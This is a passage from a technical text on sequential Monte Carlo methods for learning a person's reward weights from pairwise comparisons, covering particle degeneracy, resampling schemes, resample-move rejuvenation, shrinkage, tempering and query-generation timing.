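If the answer has a probability of 0.9 under half of the particles and 0.1 under the other half, mean(p) is 0.5 and mean(p²) is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The fraction is 0.25/0.41, or 0.61. Suppose ten answers each divide the particles this way and are independent, meaning that how well a particle fits one answer is unrelated to how well it fits the others. The fractions then multiply. Since 0.61¹⁰ is about 0.007, a thousand particles end up worth about seven equally weighted ones.

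A random particle has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten answers, so a set of a thousand contains about one such particle on average. When a set contains exactly one, that particle holds about 35% of the importance weight. 38% of sets contain none, and the robot then relies on particles that contradict at least one answer.

If people never made mistakes, the answer to each halving question would have probability 1 under half of the particles and 0 under the rest. The fraction would then be 0.5, and ten answers would leave about one particle out of a thousand. There is again a 38% chance that none survives, in which case all the totals are −∞ and the update fails.

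Real sessions usually lose particles more slowly than this. As the posterior narrows, the particles that still carry significant weight predict the same answer to more and more questions, so each new answer changes their relative weights less. The example used earlier to tune the Metropolis step size gives a more realistic estimate. There, the posterior over four weights had a standard deviation σ of 1/√(1.8t) in each direction after t answers. If that posterior is roughly Gaussian and lies well inside the unit ball, the weight ESS of particles drawn uniformly from the ball falls to a fraction 32σ⁴ of its initial value.

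| Answers | Posterior standard deviation | Weight ESS of 1,000 particles | Particles needed for a weight ESS of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.167 | 25 | 4,050 |
| 80 | 0.083 | 1.5 | 64,800 |
| 200 | 0.053 | below 1 | 405,000 |

At 200 answers, the formula gives a value below 1, but the weight ESS of a real set of particles is always at least 1. This means that probably none of the particles from the first draw are where the posterior now lies. With eight features and feature differences of the same length, a weight ESS of 100 after 200 answers would require about 17 million particles.

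Reweighting is therefore a reasonable choice for a session of 10 or 20 comparisons with four features, if the robot starts with several thousand particles. It can't support 200-query simulations such as Sadigh's.

### Why good questions speed up the collapse

A query is informative when the sampled reward weights give different probabilities for its answer, and these differences also lower the ESS of the importance weights. The table shows this for five queries, starting from equal importance weights. The last column assumes ten independent answers with the same pattern of probabilities.

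| Query | Information gain (bits) | Fraction of weight ESS kept | Left of 1,000 particles after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied: 0.5 under every particle | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Braking or overtaking, answer A | 0.35 | 0.69 | 24 |
| 0.9 under half, 0.1 under half | 0.53 | 0.61 | 7 |
| 0.95 under half, 0.05 under half | 0.71 | 0.55 | 3 |
| No mistakes: 1 under half, 0 under half | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

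The link is exact if we measure the loss by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a distribution has moved from an earlier one. For importance weights, it is the sum of Wᵢ log(Wᵢ / old Wᵢ) over all particles. A question's information gain is the divergence of the new weights from the old ones, averaged over the possible answers. A robot that picks the question with the highest gain therefore also picks the one expected to shift its importance weights most.

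*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses this divergence to define another effective sample size: the number of particles divided by exp(D), where D is the divergence from equal importance weights in nats. Each bit of divergence (0.69 nats) halves this effective sample size. It is never smaller than the usual weight ESS. After the ten answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, it is 25 instead of 7.

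On this measure, a thousand particles can absorb about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The robot needs almost exactly that much to narrow four driving weights to within 10 degrees of one direction, so it runs out of particles at about the time it reaches that accuracy. Asking random questions would only delay this, because the robot learns less from each answer and so uses up fewer particles.

### How many particles importance sampling needs

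Reweighting is a form of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution, the proposal, to estimate averages under another, the target. Here the proposal is the prior and the target is the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that roughly exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal. This threshold is sharp on a logarithmic scale if the log ratio of the two densities varies little among typical draws from the target.

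One of their examples is mathematically the same as the 0.9-and-0.1 questions. Before any reweighting, the number of answers a particle fits is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Under the posterior, it is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Each answer adds 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.368 nats to the divergence.

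| Answers | Particles needed, exp(D) | Particles needed for a weight ESS of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 141 |
| 20 | 1,570 | 19,800 |
| 30 | 62,400 | 2.8 million |

The last column comes from the variance of the importance weights, which Chatterjee and Diaconis argue often exaggerates the required sample size. But exp(D) is only the centre of the threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition for estimating small probabilities, which is that the density ratio at a typical draw from the target must become negligible compared with the number of samples. When the log ratio varies widely, the sample size therefore needs a safety margin larger than that variation. After 20 answers, one standard deviation of the log ratio corresponds to a factor of 19, which raises the requirement from 1,570 to about 30,000.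 A thousand particles are just about enough for ten such answers and far too few for 20.

If every answer is perfect, the posterior is the prior restricted to the region that fits all the answers, and t halving questions shrink this region to a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the original. Beh and colleagues show that, with plain sampling from the prior, the estimate of such a fraction becomes reliable only if the expected number of samples inside the region grows without limit. The robot must therefore more than double its particles for each additional question.

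### Directions missing from the first draw

Even perfectly balanced importance weights couldn't represent a direction that the first draw missed. Most particle filters don't have this problem because they track something that moves. In Dhayalkar's guide, the filter shifts every particle according to a motion model and adds random noise before using the next measurement. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that uses particles as guesses at a person's goal and a transition model to generate new guesses as the person acts. Preference learning usually assumes that the person's reward weights stay the same, so there is no reason to move the samples.

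If the particles' directions are uniformly random in four dimensions, the fraction of particles within an angle θ (in radians) of the true weights is (θ − sin θ cos θ)/π. Setting this to 1/1,000 gives the angle within which one of a thousand particles will lie on average. A similar formula applies in eight dimensions.

| Particles | Four features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6° | 28.9° |
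| 1,000,000 | 1.0° | 10.5° |

The nearest of a thousand particles is usually slightly closer than this, at a median angle of 8.5 degrees with four features and 27 degrees with eight. Halving the angle takes about eight times as many particles with four features and 128 times as many with eight.

A weighted average can be closer to the truth than any single particle, as long as several particles around the truth share the importance weight. Once one particle holds nearly all the weight, the estimate can't be better than that particle. A particle 29 degrees from the truth has an alignment of only 0.87. In the eight-feature example above, 200 answers would narrow the true posterior to within about 12 degrees, so the gaps between particles would limit the robot more than the noise in the answers. The particle with the most weight may also be further from the truth than the nearest one, because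 the length of w affects how well it fits the answers.

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses fixed particles in questionnaires about products. Its algorithm chooses questions by information gain, adjusted for the chance that people won't answer, and resamples after every answer. Resampling replaces particles of low importance weight with copies of heavier ones, but a copy represents the same preferences as the original. The paper proves a lower bound on the estimation error, which approaches zero as the number of answers grows. An algorithm that never creates a new particle can't keep reducing its error to match that bound, because its error also depends on the gaps between the particles in the first draw.

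### Evidence from robotics

Few robotics papers seem to reweight a fixed set of reward samples after comparisons, so there is little direct evidence of how often such sets degenerate. Sadigh, Bıyık and colleagues, and Tung and colleagues all use Markov chains instead.

In one of the closest examples, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to a finite set of candidate weights for seven driving features. After each comparison, the robot also asks which feature was most responsible for the choice. The simulations ran for up to 40 questions, and each of ten participants answered 20 questions per method. The paper doesn't state how many candidates the set contained, so one can't calculate the set's weight ESS.

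Questions with more possible answers should concentrate the weight on fewer particles faster. A comparison has two possible answers, while a comparison combined with a choice among seven features has 14 and can provide up to 3.8 bits. Three perfectly informative answers of this kind would be enough to leave about one of a thousand particles with most of the weight, although noisy answers provide much less information.

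In one simulation, after 40 questions with noisy answers, the probability of the true weights averaged 0.012, and all candidates with an alignment above 0.9 had a combined probability of about 0.6. These figures rose to 0.016 and 0.8 when the simulated users could skip feature questions. The averages show that the probability did not regularly collapse onto the true weights, but it may still have collapsed onto a neighbouring candidate in many runs.

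Basu and colleagues measured the probability of the true weights, so their candidate set must have contained them. The simulations therefore couldn't show any error caused by directions missing from the set, though a real person's weights would almost never be in it. The user study doesn't show this error either, because it compared two kinds of question rather than two ways of storing the posterior.

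Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, also use a finite set, made up of tasks they sampled while training the robot. The tasks differ in the preferred lane, speed and following distance of a car, or in where an arm should push an object. The probability of each task is its prior probability multiplied by the probabilities of all the answers so far. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) updates a fixed set of hypotheses in a similar way, but from demonstrations. As an alternative, it proposes using optimisation to search for the most probable preferences and skill level.

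Particles can also model what a person believes about the robot. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), each particle is a set of reward weights that a human learner might attribute to the robot, and the robot chooses demonstrations to correct the learner's mistakes. The method resamples to counter degeneracy and can reset the filter when it receives strongly conflicting information. The paper's tasks have only three reward features, which makes coverage much easier. With a thousand random directions in three dimensions, the nearest would be about 3.6 degrees from the true one. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) builds on this kind of model.

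### How collapse affects the questions

Zhou and Biyik note that the sampled estimate of information gain approaches the true value as the number of samples increases. Degeneracy makes the estimate less accurate. If one particle holds all the importance weight, the robot's prediction of the answer is that particle's prediction, so the two entropies in the gain formula are equal and the estimated gain is zero for every question.

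The estimate becomes too low well before that point, because the estimated gain can never exceed the entropy of the importance weights, −Σ Wᵢ log₂ Wᵢ. With 95% of the weight on one particle and 5% on another, the limit is 0.29 bits. A robot that stops when the estimated gain falls below a threshold of 0.30 bits would stop here because so few particles carry weight, even if a question could cut the true posterior in half.

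The approach of Myers and colleagues has the same weakness. Their robot asks a question only if the expected improvement to its next action exceeds a set threshold. If one task holds nearly all the probability, no answer can change the action, so every question has almost no value and the robot stops asking. If that task is wrong, the robot would carry on with it, since it asks questions while driving or pushing an object.

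A robot that asks a fixed number of questions keeps going, but its scores reflect only the differences between the surviving particles. With two such particles, any question with φ perpendicular to the difference between them has an estimated gain of zero, however uncertain the true posterior is in that direction. With four features, at least five particles must keep substantial importance weight for the scores to reflect uncertainty in every direction. A collapsed set would also make methods that build trajectories from samples, like that of Tung and colleagues, produce nearly the same trajectory each time.

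Under the logistic version of volume removal, a robot with one remaining particle would look for questions whose options have equal reward under that particle. The person would get the hardest questions available, and their answers would not change the estimate, because normalising a single importance weight always returns it to 1.

The robot's estimate of its own uncertainty also becomes misleading. Suppose a person answers 30 of the 0.9-and-0.1 questions. Under the exact posterior, there is a 65% chance that the person's true weights fit at least 27 of the answers. A random particle has about a 4 in a million chance of fitting that many, so 99.6% of the time a set of a thousand contains none that do. The robot then assigns a probability of zero to something that is more likely than not. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this. When the number of samples is far below the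 threshold, there is always some event to which the reweighted samples almost certainly assign a probability of one, although its true probability may be small.

A low weight ESS is a clear warning, and the robot can calculate it after every answer with very little computation. A high value is less conclusive because it comes from the same particles and can't reveal a region that they all missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a related check, the estimated variance of the result, can indicate success long before the estimate is accurate. They suspect that normalised checks such as the weight ESS share this flaw, but they haven't proved it. They suggest checking the largest importance weight instead, averaged over repeated draws of the whole set, and give 1% as a possible limit. A thousand particles would fail that check after four of the 0.9-and-0.1 answers, when the weight ESS is still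 138.

This check can fail too. In their counterexample, half of the target's probability sits on one of N points, while the proposal gives all N points equal probability. A sample much smaller than N will probably miss that point, in which case all its importance weights will be equal. This failure is unlikely with a logistic posterior, because its density changes smoothly and the particles nearest the peak would gain importance weight first.

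## Restoring diversity by resampling and moving samples

Once a few particles hold most of the importance weight, the robot needs new ones where the posterior is high. The usual method is to resample, which replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. A rejuvenation step then uses a Markov chain to move the copies to new positions.

### Why copies are not enough

Resampling draws M particles from the existing set so that the expected number of copies of each is proportional to its importance weight. Every copy then gets an importance weight of 1/M. This restores the weight ESS to M without adding any new reward weights. As *A practical example for the non-linear Bayesian filtering of model parameters* (2018) points out, several particles may now have the same position, so resampling alone doesn't remove the degeneracy.

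When a filter tracks a moving robot, motion noise soon spreads the copies out again. Reward weights don't move, so their copies stay together. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2024) attributes this problem to a lack of forgetting. Unlike a moving state, a fixed parameter never becomes less dependent on where it started.

Repeated resampling removes distinct particles even if the answers contain no information. Suppose 1,000 particles have equal importance weights and the robot replaces them with 1,000 independent draws from the same set. Each particle has a 37% chance of not being drawn, so about 632 distinct particles remain. About 469 remain after a second round and 158 after ten.

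### Four ways to resample

A small test case reuses the driver from the Metropolis example, for whom only speed error and closeness to other cars matter. The driver's two answers have φ₁ = (3.5, −3.0) and φ₂ = (−3.0, 1.0). The robot starts with six particles of equal importance weight.

| Particle | Reward weights (speed, other cars) | Probability of first answer | Probability of second answer | Product | Importance weight | Expected copies |
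|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.3, −0.6) | 0.679 | 0.574 | 0.390 | 0.433 | 2.60 |
| 2 | (−0.1, −0.8) | 0.886 | 0.378 | 0.334 | 0.372 | 2.23 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.976 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.41 |
| 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.945 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.44 |
| 5 | (−0.4, 0.7) | 0.029 | 0.870 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.17 |
| 6 | (−0.7, 0.4) | 0.025 | 0.924 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.16 |

If the expected copies are laid end to end, they form a line of length 6, with particle 1 covering 0 to 2.60 and particle 2 covering 2.60 to 4.83. Three of the common methods place six points on this line and copy the particle under each point. Residual resampling first gives each particle as many copies as the whole-number part of its expected count.

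| Method | How it works | Copies of particle 1 | Copies of particle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | Six independent random points | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Residual | Two copies each of particles 1 and 2, then two random draws in proportion to the leftover fractions | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Stratified | One random point in each interval of length 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Systematic | One random point in the first interval, then five more at a spacing of 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

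All four methods give each particle the right number of copies on average, but multinomial resampling adds the most noise. In this example, it has a 3% chance of losing particle 1, which holds 43% of the importance weight. *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering* (Douc, Cappé and Moulines, 2005) proves that residual and stratified resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. Only systematic resampling guarantees that every count stays within one copy of its expected value. The paper states that residual and stratified resampling do this too, but stratified resampling gives particle 2 a single copy about 10% of the time, when its expected count is 2.23.

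Systematic resampling has a weakness, which Douc and colleagues demonstrate with a set that alternates between two values. Suppose 1,000 particles alternate between cautious and impatient drivers, and the cautious ones hold 75% of the importance weight, split equally among them. The cautious share of the new set has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points with multinomial resampling, 1.1 with residual or stratified resampling, and 25 with systematic resampling. The systematic figure is so high because the evenly spaced points line up with the alternating pattern, which makes the new set either half cautious or entirely cautious. Shuffling the particles first removes the problem.

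*On resampling schemes for particle filters with weakly informative observations* (2022) finds that grouping particles by whether their importance weight is above or below the average before systematic resampling can work better than leaving them unsorted. Stratified resampling is a safe default for a robot, since it has a variance guarantee and its running time is proportional to the number of particles. The choice of resampling method matters much less than how the copied particles are moved afterwards.

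### When to resample

Resampling adds noise and discards particles, so it makes sense to wait until the importance weights have become uneven. *ABC Samplers* (2018) gives M/2 as the typical threshold for the weight ESS. In the example, the weight ESS is 4.05 after the first answer and 2.97 after the second, just below the threshold of 3.

The threshold is a convention, and some methods set it higher. *An Adaptive Resample-Move Algorithm for Estimating Normalizing Constants* (2016) suggests 0.7M. A higher threshold means resampling more often, with fewer copies of each particle. M/2 is still used. In *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026) run a filter with 1,000 particles and resample systematically when the weight ESS falls below 500.

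### The resample-move algorithm

Gilks and Berzuini published resample-move in 2001, and in 2002 Chopin described a version for fixed parameters that adds the data piece by piece. McGree, Drovandi and colleagues (2015), in *A pseudo-marginal sequential Monte Carlo algorithm for random effects models*, set out the steps for experiments that choose each measurement from the results so far. For comparisons, the algorithm is:

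1. Draw M particles from the prior, each with importance weight 1/M.
2. Choose a query from the weighted particles, show it to the person and store φ and the answer.
3. Multiply each importance weight by the probability of the answer under that particle, then normalise.
4. Compute the weight ESS. If it is at least M/2, return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, compute the weighted covariance Σ of the particles.
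6. Resample M particles and reset every importance weight to 1/M.
7. Apply R Metropolis steps to each particle. Each step proposes w′ from a Gaussian centred on w with covariance (2.4²/d)Σ, and accepts it with probability min(1, p(w′ | all answers) / p(w | all answers)).
8. Return to step 2.

McGree and colleagues do not specify how to scale the covariance. The factor 2.4²/d is the one Haario and colleagues use for adaptive Metropolis. The pseudocode also resamples and moves the particles after the final observation, regardless of the weight ESS, so that they end up equally weighted.

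If a particle is a draw from the posterior, the Metropolis rule guarantees that it is still one after each step, so its importance weight can stay at 1/M. If the particles follow the posterior only approximately, a step can't take their distribution further from it. The robot can therefore stop after any number of steps without introducing an error. *Dynamic filtering of static dipoles in magnetoencephalography* (2012), which uses resample-move to locate sources of brain activity, notes that the method's validity doesn't depend on the chain converging. The first points of a fresh chain depend on an arbitrary starting position, so stopping it too early can introduce an error.

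The proposal covariance comes from the same particles that the chain moves, so the moves aren't completely independent of the set. This makes the method slightly approximate, but the effect shrinks as M grows, and the covariance stays fixed while the particles move.

The robot must store every past answer because the ratio in step 7 involves the whole posterior. For the car, each answer takes only four numbers and a sign to store, but each Metropolis step has to go through all the answers again, so the moves take longer as the session continues. The earlier answers remain part of the target even after step 6 resets the importance weights. If the acceptance ratio used only the latest answer, the particles would drift towards reward weights that fit that answer and contradict the others.

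The algorithm can also be used to compare answer models. Before normalising, the updated importance weights sum to p̄_q, the probability that the robot gave to the answer it received. Multiplying these values over a session estimates the probability of all the answers under the model. A robot could run one set of particles for each of two noise levels β and see which level predicts the person's answers better. McGree and colleagues use the same product to weigh alternative models of an experiment.

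### One complete pass

The six particles have just fallen below the threshold. Their weighted mean is (−0.08, −0.54), and their standard deviations are 0.40 for speed error and 0.36 for closeness to other cars, with a correlation of 0.29. The usual scaling gives the proposals standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.60.

Systematic resampling starts from a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.1, the six points are 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1. Three of them fall on particle 1, two on particle 2 and one on particle 3. The new set has six particles with equal importance weights but only three different positions, and its mean has moved by chance to (−0.05, −0.62). The robot should therefore calculate any estimate it needs before resampling.

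One Metropolis step then gives the following results. The products are the probabilities of both answers together.

| Copy of | Current product | Proposal | Proposed product | Ratio | Random number | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle 1 | 0.390 | (0.1, −0.5) | 0.268 | 0.69 | 0.42 | (0.1, −0.5) |
| Particle 1 | 0.390 | (−0.8, −1.0) | outside the ball | 0 | not needed | (−0.3, −0.6) |
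| Particle 1 | 0.390 | (−0.5, −0.2) | 0.189 | 0.48 | 0.65 | (−0.3, −0.6) |
| Particle 2 | 0.334 | (−0.4, −0.7) | 0.416 | 1.24 | not needed | (−0.4, −0.7) |
| Particle 2 | 0.334 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.214 | 0.64 | 0.81 | (−0.1, −0.8) |
| Particle 3 | 0.061 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.234 | 3.81 | not needed | (0.2, −0.4) |

The set now has five different positions instead of three. The third row shows why the ratio must include both answers. If it used only the second answer, the proposal (−0.5, −0.2) would have a ratio of 1.37, and the sampler would always accept it, although it fits the first answer badly.

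Two copies of particle 1 still share a position, so the robot should repeat the step. If each proposal has a probability p of acceptance, the probability that a particle does not move in R steps is (1 − p)^R. To keep this below 1%, the robot needs seven steps at an acceptance rate of 50% and 13 at 30%. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) estimates p from one trial move of every particle, then uses the estimate to set the number of moves.

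### What the moves cost

Suppose each answer reduces the weight ESS to 0.61 of its previous value, as in the 0.9-and-0.1 questions. The weight ESS is then 0.61M after one answer and 0.61² × M, or about 0.37M, after two. The threshold is M/2, so the robot resamples and moves the particles after every second answer, or ten times in a session of 20 answers.

With 1,000 particles and 13 moves each, every rejuvenation takes 13,000 Metropolis steps, slightly more than the 12,000 steps for the fresh chain in the earlier example. The table compares the multiplications needed for a session with 20 answers and four features.

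| Method | Multiplications | Metropolis steps in sequence per update |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh chain after every answer | 10.1 million | 12,000 |
| Fresh chain after every second answer, reweighting in between | 5.3 million | 12,000 |
| Resample-move | 5.8 million | 13 |

Resample-move needs fewer multiplications than running a fresh chain after every answer only because it skips every other update, and a fresh chain could skip them too. Its real advantage, shown in the last column, is that 1,000 particles can all move at the same time on a graphics card or in one matrix operation, while a single chain has to take its steps one after another. The particles also start close to the posterior, so they need no long burn-in. If each one had to start at an arbitrary point and run for 2,000 steps, the parallel version would take two million steps in total per update.

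The weight ESS falls to the threshold less often later in a long session. In the Gaussian example used to tune the Metropolis step size, where information about the four weights builds up evenly, the weight ESS typically halves each time the number of answers grows by about 23%. Between the 20th and the 200th answer, the robot would rejuvenate the particles about 11 times instead of 90.

### Added noise and kernel shrinkage

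Adding a little random noise to each copy separates them with less computation. This doesn't use past answers, so the amount of computation doesn't grow during the session. But the noise widens the distribution even though the robot has learned nothing to justify it. If the particles have covariance V and the noise has covariance h²V, the new covariance is (1 + h²)V. With h² = 0.04, ten rounds of noise increase the variance by 48%, apart from any narrowing due to new answers. Temfack and Wyse describe this accumulated error as overdispersion.

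Liu and West proposed a correction in 2001. Before adding the noise, their method pulls each resampled particle slightly towards the weighted mean m:

new w = a × w + (1 − a) × m + noise with covariance h²V, where a² + h² = 1

The pull reduces the covariance to a²V and the noise adds h²V, so the total is V again. The mean doesn't change either. Liu and West recommend values of a between about 0.974 and 0.995. With a = 0.98, a copy of particle 1 in the example moves slightly, from (−0.3, −0.6) to (−0.296, −0.599), and then receives noise with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07, which separates it from the other copies.

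Shrinkage preserves the mean and covariance of the distribution but not its shape. It is a reasonable approximation when the posterior is nearly Gaussian, as it tends to be after many comparisons. It works less well early on, when much of the posterior lies near the surface of the unit ball and the noise can push particles outside. Redrawing the noise until the particle lands inside changes the mean and covariance. If the posterior has two peaks, shrinkage also moves particles into the gap between them.

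The resampling step in *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information* (2020) similarly produces new parameter values without reprocessing earlier data, but it doesn't exactly preserve the distribution of the particles. The paper deals with models that can simulate data but can't calculate its probability, for which reprocessing would take a long time. A logistic answer model is quick to evaluate, so a robot with a few dozen answers gains little from an approximate move.

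Noise is appropriate if the person's preferences change. Manathunga and colleagues let the transmission rate in an epidemic model take a small random step each round. In one simulation, they multiplied the true rate by 1.55 without building this jump into the filter. The filter took 5.2 rounds on average to get back to within 15% of the true rate. A robot could track a person's changing preferences in the same way, but its estimate would be less precise for someone whose preferences stay the same.

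### Tempering a sharp answer

A single surprising answer can concentrate most of the weight on a small fraction of the particles. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.99 under 10% of the particles and 0.01 under the rest, so its overall predicted probability is 0.108. If the person gives this answer, the weight ESS of 1,000 particles falls to 119, and resampling makes about nine copies of each of the 100 particles that gave it high probability.

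Tempering introduces the answer gradually. The robot raises its probability to a power γ, which starts at 0 and increases to 1, and rejuvenates the particles on the way. The target of each move is the posterior from the earlier answers multiplied by P(q | Q, w)^γ. *Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* (2020) describes an automatic rule, which uses bisection to find the largest power that keeps the weight ESS at or above the threshold. In the example it would work as follows:

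1. At γ = 0.39, the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 6 instead of 99, and the weight ESS is 500. The robot resamples, which makes about four copies of each particle that predicted the answer, and moves them apart. These now make up 40% of the set.
2. At γ = 0.93, the weight ESS is again 500. Resampling makes about two copies of each of the 400 and raises their share to 89%, and the robot moves them again.
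3. At γ = 1, the weight ESS has fallen by less than 1% since the last rejuvenation, so no further moves are necessary.

The robot never has to spread out nine copies of the same particle at once, but it runs two rounds of moves instead of one.

Ordinary comparisons seldom need tempering. If half of the particles predict each answer, even an answer from a person who never makes mistakes only halves the weight ESS. Tempering is more useful for surprising answers, queries with many possible answers, and batches of answers that arrive together. *PASOA* (Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues) uses tempering when selecting experiments by information gain, because that selection rule can make ordinary sequential Monte Carlo perform worse.

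### Adaptive experiments with discrete answers

Statisticians have used these methods for experiments that closely resemble preference queries. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian sequentially designed experiments for discrete data*, Drovandi, McGree and Pettitt (2013) use particles to choose the next stimulus in experiments with discrete outcomes, and reweight the particles after each observation. The goal is to find a target stimulus, such as the dose that produces a response in a given share of cases. They combine a flexible curve relating stimulus to response with a hybrid design score, which can give more robust estimates when both the curve and its parameters are uncertain. They apply the algorithm to hypothetical clinical trials and laboratory dose tests.

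Azadi, Fearnhead and colleagues, in *Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design for Binary Response data*, study an even closer match to the robot's problem. A clinician applies a small electric current to a nerve and records whether a motor unit (a nerve cell and its muscle fibres) fires. The probability of firing at current s is:

P(fires) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(s − m)))

Here m is the current at which the unit fires half the time, and b is the steepness of the curve. Since b(s − m) = b × s − bm × 1, the curve is the logistic answer model with reward weights (b, −bm) and feature difference (s, 1). The algorithm picks the current that minimises the expected posterior variance of a chosen quantity, such as m.

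The algorithm starts with 4,000 particles, made by combining 100 values of b with 40 values of m. When the weight ESS drops below 2,000, it draws 10,000 new particles using Liu and West's method with a = 0.98. The threshold stays at 2,000, so after the first redraw it refreshes the set only when the weight ESS falls below 20% of the set's size.

The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments, each with parameters drawn from the prior. The existing procedure steps from the weakest current to the strongest. With 60 to 70 adaptively chosen stimuli, the researchers estimated m as accurately as that procedure did with 200. Their method also did better than two other adaptive designs at finding the current that makes the unit fire 75% of the time. It reached half of its final accuracy after about 100 observations, while the other two designs needed more than 190 and more than 200.

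The gain in accuracy comes from better questions. All the designs in the comparison used sequential Monte Carlo to update their estimates, so the results don't show how Liu and West's method compares with Metropolis moves. They suggest that a refreshed set of particles remains useful over 200 binary answers, at least with two unknown parameters.

To save time, the algorithm deletes any particle whose importance weight falls below 0.00003. In a set of 10,000, each particle starts with a weight of 0.0001, so the algorithm deletes it once its weight falls below 30% of that. This is risky to copy because it cuts off the tails of the posterior and could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

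### How rejuvenation fails

After resampling, the weight ESS is M by definition, even if all M particles are identical, so it can't be used to check whether the moves have worked. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024), which learns from rankings and comparisons, counts the distinct particles instead. It repeats the moves until more than half of the particles are distinct or it reaches a maximum number of repetitions.

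Particles can have different positions and still be almost identical. If the step size is only 5% of the posterior's standard deviation, 13 accepted steps take a particle about 0.18 standard deviations from where it started, so the copies remain in tight clusters around their originals. The rule that sets the number of moves from the acceptance rate makes this worse, because tiny steps have a high acceptance rate, and at 95% the rule gives only two moves. It is safer to check how far the particles have travelled relative to the posterior's spread.

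A poor step size often results from waiting too long to resample. With a weight ESS of 3, the weighted covariance is on average about a third too small. With four features, the covariance of fewer than five different particles is zero in at least one direction, so the proposals never move in that direction. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, as adaptive Metropolis does, lets the proposals move in every direction but doesn't give them the right size. The robot can avoid most of these problems by resampling when the weight ESS falls to M/2, or by tempering when one answer would take the ESS far below that threshold.

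Rejuvenation can also lose a peak when the posterior has more than one. The standard logistic posterior has only one, but models that allow for careless mistakes or several people can have more. Suppose a second peak holds 1% of the probability. With 100 equally weighted particles, one round of multinomial resampling has a 37% chance of removing every particle on that peak. With 1,000, the peak almost always keeps some particles after one round, but after ten rounds the random error in its share has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, as large as the share itself. Small Metropolis steps can't correct the share because they seldom cross the gap between the peaks. Temfack and Wyse's claim that sequential Monte Carlo avoids the mixing problems of Markov chains holds only while every peak still has particles.

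One solution is to move particles in larger jumps. *Sequential Monte Carlo on large binary sampling spaces* (2011) studies parameters that can only be 0 or 1 and finds it practically impossible to make the method work with small local moves. It instead fits a distribution to the weighted particles and draws each proposal from it, regardless of the particle's current position. Such a proposal can move a particle from one peak to another, but the fitted distribution is unlikely to include a peak where no particles remain.

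## Choosing between a fresh chain, reweighting and other approximations

For a linear reward with four to eight features and a few dozen comparisons, running a fresh Markov chain after every answer is the best default, because it takes well under a second per query in compiled code. The alternatives are worth the added complexity when the robot must respond faster, or when the reward model is too large or the posterior too irregular for a single chain.

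### Where the waiting time goes

The 45-second waits in the Fetch study come from an experiment first reported by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Each participant spent about half an hour training the robot. If that includes the waiting, the 15 waits took up more than a third of the time. Palan and colleagues planned to speed up the system with distributed optimisation, which suggests they thought the search for trajectories caused more of the delay than the sampling did.

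In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh timed two ways of producing questions. The one-at-a-time method draws new samples after each answer and builds two trajectories by numerical optimisation. The batch method draws 1,000 samples, scores 500,000 ready-made questions and picks ten of them. For driving, the one-at-a-time method took 36 seconds per question and the batch method averaged about 3. With the batch method, the person therefore waits about half a minute and then answers ten questions in a row.

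The researchers don't say how much of each wait was sampling, but every batch includes one full sampling run, so sampling can't take longer than the fastest batch. If both methods used the same sampler settings, the rest of the one-at-a-time wait must be query optimisation.

| Task | Reward features | One query at a time | Fastest batch of ten, in total | Least share of the one-at-a-time wait due to optimisation |
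|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 36 s | 29 s | 20% |
| Tossing an object | 4 | 46 s | 29 s | 37% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 69 s | 30 s | 56% |
| Swimmer | 3 | 146 s | 29 s | 80% |

The true shares are probably higher, because each batch also requires scoring half a million queries. The swimmer has the fewest features, but its questions take the longest to generate, which the time needed to run a Markov chain can't explain. With the Fetch arm, the one-at-a-time method was too slow to include.

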